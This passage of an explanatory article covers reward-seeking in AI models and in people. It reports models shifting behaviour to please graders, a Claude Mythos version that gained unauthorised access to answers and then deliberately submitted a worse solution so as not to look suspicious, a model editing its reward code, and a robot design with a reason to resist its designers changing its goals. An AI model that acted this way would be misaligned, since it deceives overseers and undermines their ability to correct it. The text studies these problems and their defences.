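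Højmark and colleagues checked their method on three models, each trained to please either the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. It usually identified the right target, although the model trained to please users still slightly favoured the grader in three of four tests. They also tried it on two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks that rewarded cheating. In one set of short tasks, the average shift towards the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in a cheating version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in a cheating version of Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned the tricks these models had learned, so at least the gpt-oss-120b version had probably learned something broader.

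The evidence is limited because the trend over training comes from a single run of one model, and most of the tasks were short. The researchers also had to adjust the documents many times to get reliable results, so a failure to find reward-seeking in a new model might only mean that the documents hadn't worked. The supposed rules from OpenAI's leadership about quotation marks were also rather strange, which may have made them easier to ignore. This could make the grader's influence look larger than it was at any one time, but it doesn't explain why the influence grew during training.

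Models sometimes write openly about their graders. One late version of o3, asked for a random odd number, answered 4 after noticing stray text suggesting that a grader rewarded even numbers. In tests designed to bring out this behaviour, the early and late versions reasoned about graders in 30–32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. These rates barely changed over training, but the models' sensitivity to their beliefs about the grader did change, so what a model writes about graders may be a poor guide to how much graders influence it.

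Models may also take account of a grader without mentioning it. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity showed signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even when neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. When researchers reduced the activity that represented the grader in Claude Fable 5, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell. The second result is stronger evidence because it shows that the representation affected what the model did.

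Another case fits Byrnes's warning about getting caught. A version of Claude Mythos gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious". A model pursuing only the highest score on that task would have submitted the correct answers.

### Telling a desire for reward from a habit

A habit, a desire for the intended object and a desire for reward can all produce the same behaviour in training. They should come apart when circumstances change:

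| Change | Agent that wants the object | Agent that wants reward | Agent with a habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task stops earning reward | Keeps doing the task | Stops once it knows | Carries on until training changes it |
| A new trick earns reward without the task | Ignores the trick | Uses the trick | Ignores it, unless it resembles an old one |
| The usual method stops working | Finds another way to do the task | Finds another way to get reward | Repeats the usual method |

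The agent must know about the change but have had no training on it, since a few rewards for the new trick could create a new habit. Marks and colleagues' model exploited biases it had only read about, and the copies of o3 responded to documents that included no reward for pleasing a grader, so both results count against simple habit as the explanation.

They do not show that a model wants the reward signal itself. A model could aim for a grader's approval of its work without caring about the number that training computes from that approval. By Turner's definition, a reward optimiser would choose a higher reward over a finished task in many different settings, and would do so by tampering with the signal or deceiving whoever provides it.

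The most direct test of tampering is *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2024), which trained a model on a series of tasks that it could exploit in increasingly serious ways, then gave it a chance to edit the code that calculated its reward. The model did so in well under 1% of trials. Turner counts this rarity as support for his view, but the few cases show that dishonesty in easier tasks can spread to tampering with the reward. Models have become far more capable since then, so the low rate may not apply to current ones.

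An agent that passed Turner's test might still want reward only as a means, seeking high scores so that training would not change some other goal. Højmark and colleagues don't try to separate this agent from one that values approval for its own sake, because the two behave alike while someone is grading them. Researchers could try to tell the two apart by offering each a high score that would not affect its training or future use. Only the agent that values approval for its own sake should want that score. But this test works only if the agent believes the offer, and an agent protecting a hidden goal would have good reason to suspect a trap.

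## Can an agent notice and discount a misleading reward signal?

De Font-Reaulx compares a manufactured reward to an optical illusion that we can set aside once we know its source, and concludes that a rational agent would not wirehead (produce the signal for its own sake). People discount signals they know to be misleading, but usually only in part. For example, many smokers know that nicotine causes their craving but still smoke, and people who know that the sweetness of diet drinks comes without sugar still buy them.

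### How far knowledge changes craving and pleasure

Nickel-Grenke, Wüllhorst and colleagues (2026), in *Regulation of Craving*, asked male smokers to go without cigarettes and food for three hours, then showed them pictures of cigarettes and high-calorie food. Before each picture, they told the smokers to think about either the short-term pleasure of consuming the item or the long-term harm. In the control group of 35, craving was much lower when the smokers thought about harm (an effect size of 1.71, where 0.8 counts as large). Activity was also lower in the ventral striatum and in a part of the frontal cortex that tracks value. There was no neutral condition, so pleasant thoughts raising craving may explain some of the difference. The smokers could also have guessed which ratings the experimenters expected.

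A smoker can think about lung disease without deciding that a craving is false. Gu, Lohrenz and colleagues (2016), in *Belief about Nicotine Modulates Subjective Craving and Insula Activity in Deprived Smokers*, came closer to testing beliefs about the signal itself. On each of four days, 24 smokers who had not smoked since midnight received a cigarette with either a normal dose of nicotine or almost none. The experimenters told them on two of the days that it contained nicotine, and on the other two that it didn't. Half of these statements were false. Craving fell only when the cigarette contained nicotine and the smokers believed that it did. The effect of the same dose therefore depended on what the smokers believed, although 24 people is a small sample.

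Beliefs can also change pleasure. Mainetto, Westwater and colleagues (2026), in *Expectation Modulates Hedonic Experiences and Midbrain Responses to Sweet Flavor*, screened 99 people and chose 27 who could barely distinguish ordinary lemonade from the diet version. In a brain scanner, these people saw a picture indicating which drink was coming, but it was wrong half the time. When they expected sugar, they enjoyed the diet lemonade more and their midbrains responded more strongly to it. They enjoyed the sugary lemonade less when they expected sweetener. People who can easily taste the difference might rely less on the picture.

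*Disinformation elicits learning biases* (Vidal-Perez, Dolan and Moran, 2026) tested how people treat a signal they know to be unreliable. Its 204 players chose between two slot machines at a time, one that paid out 75% of the time and one that paid out 25% of the time. They never saw the real result, only a report from one of three computer characters. The players knew that one character's reports were always true, another's were true 75% of the time, and the third's were true half the time. The players' bonus depended on the real results.

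A character whose reports are true half the time is no more informative than a coin toss, so the players should have ignored it. But they were about five percentage points more likely to repeat a choice after this character reported a win than after it reported a loss. This effect was less than a fifth as strong as that of the reliable character's reports, so the players had discounted the unreliable character heavily but not completely. The experimenters never pointed out that its reports were equivalent to random ones, and the effect appeared in only one of two experiments.

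The players also discounted reported losses more than reported wins. They learned from wins reported by both unreliable characters, but not detectably from losses. Vidal-Perez and colleagues had suspected that people would believe welcome reports and dismiss unwelcome ones as lies. A simple tendency to repeat earlier choices explains some of this pattern, but probably not all of it. If people treat their own reward signals the same way, they will be better at discounting misleading disappointments than misleading highs.

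Outside the laboratory, people often crave things they have decided against. Robinson and Berridge describe addicted people who have strong urges despite sincerely wanting to quit, as we would expect from sensitization. *Within-person associations between psychological and contextual factors and lapse incidence in smokers* combined studies in which people trying to quit reported their feelings repeatedly during daily life. Stronger craving was associated with 71% higher odds of a lapse, even though these smokers had already decided that they didn't want to smoke.

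### Illusions that survive an explanation

Visual illusions such as the Müller-Lyer lines are even more resistant to knowledge, as *How does the primate brain combine generative and discriminative computations in vision?* notes. But *Cognitive Penetration and Predictive Coding* points out that such cases show only that knowledge sometimes doesn't affect perception, not that it never does. The lemonade experiment suggests that pleasure is easier to influence than the apparent length of a line.

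Long practice may work better than an explanation. Wincza, Hartley and colleagues (2025), in *Specific visual expertise reduces susceptibility to visual illusions*, tested 44 professional or trainee interpreters of medical scans and 107 students. In one illusion, a circle looks bigger than it is because smaller circles surround it. When the surroundings were misleading, the experts correctly picked the larger of two circles 49% of the time and the students 29%. Guessing would give 50%, so the experts avoided the students' systematic error but did no better than chance. The experts also did better than the students on two other illusions, including the Müller-Lyer lines when the real difference in length was large, but not on a fourth.

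There is some similar evidence about food. According to *BOLD activity during emotion reappraisal positively correlates with dietary self-control success*, people who practise thinking differently about tempting foods go on to make healthier choices, but it is unclear how far the skill generalises.

### Two worlds with the same signal

All these people had information from outside the signal, such as a warning label or an experimenter's statement. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) examines what an artificial agent can do if it sees only its reward and its current state. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then gives the maximum reading.

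In their model, each state s has a true reward R(s) between 0 and 1. A corruption function C turns this into the reward the agent observes:

observed reward = C_s(R(s))

C leaves the reward unchanged in most states, but in the shower it turns any true reward into 1. The agent should maximise the true reward, but it is given neither R nor C. Everitt and colleagues measure its performance by its regret, which is how much less true reward it gets than the best possible agent that is given both.

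They prove that no agent can do well if any true reward and any corruption are possible. For every world, they construct a mirror world with these functions:

R′(s) = 1 − R(s)

C′_s(x) = C_s(1 − x)

The mirror world reverses every true reward, and its corruption function reverses them back before doing what the original one did. The observed rewards are therefore identical. Suppose the robot can either stand in the shower or bake cakes:

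| Activity | Observed reward | True reward in world A | True reward in world B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing in the shower | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Baking cakes | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

In world A, the shower breaks the sensor and the reward for baking is accurate. In world B, the designers want the robot in the shower, and the sensor exaggerates the value of cakes. If the robot spends a fraction p of its time in the shower, its average true reward is 0.8(1 − p) in world A and 0.2 + 0.8p in world B. These always add up to 1, so changing p to raise the reward in one world lowers it by the same amount in the other.

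The best agent would get 0.8 in world A and 1 in world B, so the robot's regret is 0.8p in A and 0.8(1 − p) in B. Splitting its time equally limits the regret to 0.4 in either world, and no strategy guarantees less. The worst strategy has a regret of 0.8 in one of the worlds. In the general theorem, too, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

World B seems absurd to us because we already know a lot about showers, cakes and what people want from robots. The theorem applies only to an agent that can't rule out any form of corruption, so the practical question is which assumptions would be both true and useful.

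### Treating reward as evidence is not enough

Everitt and colleagues next make the problem much easier by assuming that at most a few states have false rewards, many states have high true rewards, and the agent can reach any state and stay there. Even then, an ordinary agent, which maximises observed reward, can do almost as badly as possible, and so can an agent that treats observed reward as evidence about true reward.

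To see why, suppose there are 100 activities whose observed rewards are 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1. After trying them all, the evidence-based agent settles on the activity it thinks is most likely to be good, say the one with an observed reward of 1. But in one possible world, that activity is really worth 0.01 and the activity with the lowest observed reward is really worth 1. Only two of the 100 rewards are false, but the agent will never find out, so its regret is 0.99 at every step.

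This is a worst case, in which the false rewards happen to be where they do the most harm. If the agent starts with accurate beliefs about which errors are likely, it will do as well on average as any agent could with the same evidence. The theorem also doesn't refute de Font-Reaulx's claim, because the agent isn't choosing a signal that it knows to be false. But an agent with no desire to wirehead could still do so by mistake.

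### Checking one source against another

The robot can learn about the shower's reward only while it is in the shower, where its sensor is broken. Everitt and colleagues therefore consider agents that can learn about one state while in another. For example, the robot could ask someone in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is a good idea.

In their simplest example, there are two states and at most one of them gives false reports. If an agent can observe only the state it is in, and gets a reward of 0 in the first and 1 in the second, the true rewards could be 0 and 1, but they could also both be 0 or both be 1. Suppose instead the agent can ask about both states from either one, and gets the answers 0 and 1 each time. For either answer to be wrong, both states would have to give false reports, which the agent knows is impossible, so the true rewards must be 0 and 1.

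More generally, the agent can learn every true reward if it can observe each state either from a state guaranteed to be reliable or from enough different states. If at most q states give false reports, more than 2q reports about the same state are enough. With two unreliable states, for example, at least three of five reports will be true, so the majority is right.

Everitt and colleagues suggest that careful human evaluations and stories could both provide this kind of check, since stories describe the value of situations the agent isn't in. They note that people also learn values from several sources, including pleasure and pain, watching others, stories and their parents' judgements. In animals, signals from the gut provide a similar check on signals from the tongue.

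Majority voting works only if errors depend on where the agent is, not on what it is asking about. A broken sensor in the shower fits this assumption because it doesn't affect what people say in the kitchen. The assumption fails if everyone the agent asks shares a prejudice, such as overvaluing flattery, and five reports are then no better than one.

### Choosing at random among good options

When an agent has only its reward to guide it, Everitt and colleagues recommend quantilisation, an idea from the AI researcher Jessica Taylor. The agent finds all the states whose observed reward is above some threshold, picks one at random, and stays there. This helps if false rewards are rare and good options are common, because most of the high rewards are then real, even though the highest may well be false.

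One experiment used a simulated grid of 25 tiles. One of them, the false tile, had an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. Up to four goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9, and the rest had a reward of 0.1. An ordinary learning agent spent nearly all its time on the false tile. With four goal tiles, its average observed reward was 0.92, but its average true reward was 0.009. The quantilising agent's average true reward was between 0.67 and 0.77, depending on the threshold. That is close to the 0.72 expected from choosing at random among the four goal tiles and the false one (0.9 × 4/5). With one goal tile, its average fell to between 0.05 and 0.38. Individual runs also varied a lot, because an agent that picks the false tile stays on it.

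The same idea applies to a language model that writes many answers and shows the user one. In the earlier best-of-n example with a rare undeserved bonus, picking the highest-scoring of 1,000 answers gave an expected quality of 0.97. Picking at random from the ten highest-scoring answers raises this to about 1.7, because the chance of showing an answer with the bonus falls from 63% to about 10%. Without the bonus, the random choice would lower the expected quality from 2.29 to about 1.87. Quantilisation therefore loses some quality when the scores are sound, but protects against a few scores being badly wrong.

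Choosing at random works less well in realistic tasks, where an agent usually has to keep moving to earn reward. Thousands of plans may visit the same state with a false reward, so picking a plan at random wouldn't avoid that state. Everitt and colleagues describe a version that spreads its choices over plans that earn reward in different states, but they say it needs too much data and computation to be practical.

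### Judging plans by present goals

A different approach is to design the agent to ignore future reward signals when it chooses a plan. It predicts what each plan would do to the world and evaluates the result with its current utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome according to how good it is.

Suppose a cleaning robot's utility function gives one point for each clean room. The robot could clean eight rooms and get a reward signal of 8, or tamper with its sensor and get a signal of 10 while every room stays dirty. A robot that maximises its future signal would tamper with the sensor, much like the agent in Cohen and colleagues' argument, which holds a card in front of the camera. A robot that judges outcomes by its present utility function would give cleaning 8 points and tampering 0. It would also reject a plan to rewrite its utility function so that dirty rooms earned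 points, because its present function gives dirty rooms none.

The main objection is that this protects bad goals as well as good ones. Suppose the designers forgot about fragile objects, and the robot cleans ten rooms a day but breaks vases. They want to give it a new utility function that would make it more careful but clean only eight. By the robot's current utility function, the change would mean two fewer clean rooms a day and no benefit, so the robot has a reason to prevent it. The designers could remove that reason by making the robot ignore possible changes to its utility function when it plans, but then it would also have no reason to avoid damaging the equipment they need to make the changes.

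This design also relies on the agent knowing what state the world is in. If a faulty camera makes dirty rooms look clean, the robot will leave them dirty. Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent always knows its state, and leave open what would happen if that information were corrupt too.

### Learning the goal from a person

In 2016, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed a design called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. A person and a robot both try to maximise the same reward function, but only the person knows what it is. The robot has to work it out from what the person does. If the person keeps the robot away from a vase, that is evidence that they value it. The robot can accept correction because it doesn't assume that it already knows the goal.

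According to Everitt and colleagues, AI safety researchers have disagreed about whether such a robot could wirehead. Some argue that it has no incentive to corrupt the signal, since it uses its observations only as evidence. Everitt and colleagues reply with a counterexample in which the evidence is misleading. It involves two abstract states, which we can think of as a kitchen and a bathroom.

In the bathroom, steam on the robot's camera makes the person always appear to be trying to stay. When the robot lets the person influence where they go, they end up in the kitchen half the time. The person may want to stay and fail half the time, or may want to leave and succeed half the time, in which case the camera is wrong. Both explanations predict the same observations, so if the robot begins 60% confident that the camera works, it will still be 60% confident after 1,000 attempts, and it will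 choose the bathroom. It can't check its conclusion from the kitchen, because nothing the person does there affects where they go next.

A second person who could describe the first person's preferences in the kitchen would solve the problem. Everitt and colleagues also acknowledge that fooling this robot takes a much more contrived situation than fooling an ordinary reinforcement learner.

People's behaviour can be misleading even when a robot observes it perfectly. A robot watching a smoker who sincerely wants to quit would see someone who keeps buying cigarettes. To infer the right goal, it would have to take into account that people can come to want something more without liking it more, or at least that they sometimes act against their own aims.

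### Several reward models instead of one

Developers of language models can apply the idea of cross-checking by training several reward models, known together as an ensemble. They can then use the lowest of the scores, or subtract a penalty when the models disagree. In the table below, the penalty is one standard deviation, a measure of how far the scores are spread out. (Developers first have to put the models' scores on a common scale.)

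| Answer | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Lowest | Average minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 2.0 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Answer that fools one model | 5.0 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 2.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Answer that fools all three | 4.0 | 4.1 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 3.9 |

A plain average would rank the second answer above the good one. Using the lowest score or the penalty corrects this, but like majority voting, neither method helps when the models agree, as they do about the third answer.

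Reward models seem to share many errors. The ten that Christian and colleagues tested in 2025 agreed with each other much more than they agreed with people, though the people had a somewhat different task. An ensemble would probably help more with the biases that reward models inherit from their base models, provided that the base models differ. Reward models built on Llama and Gemma would disagree, signaling a possible error, in some cases where three built on Llama would agree.

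Developers can also repair a single reward model by retraining it on corrected examples. The earlier attempts with empty answers and with jargon suggest that this works best when developers can say exactly what is wrong with the model.
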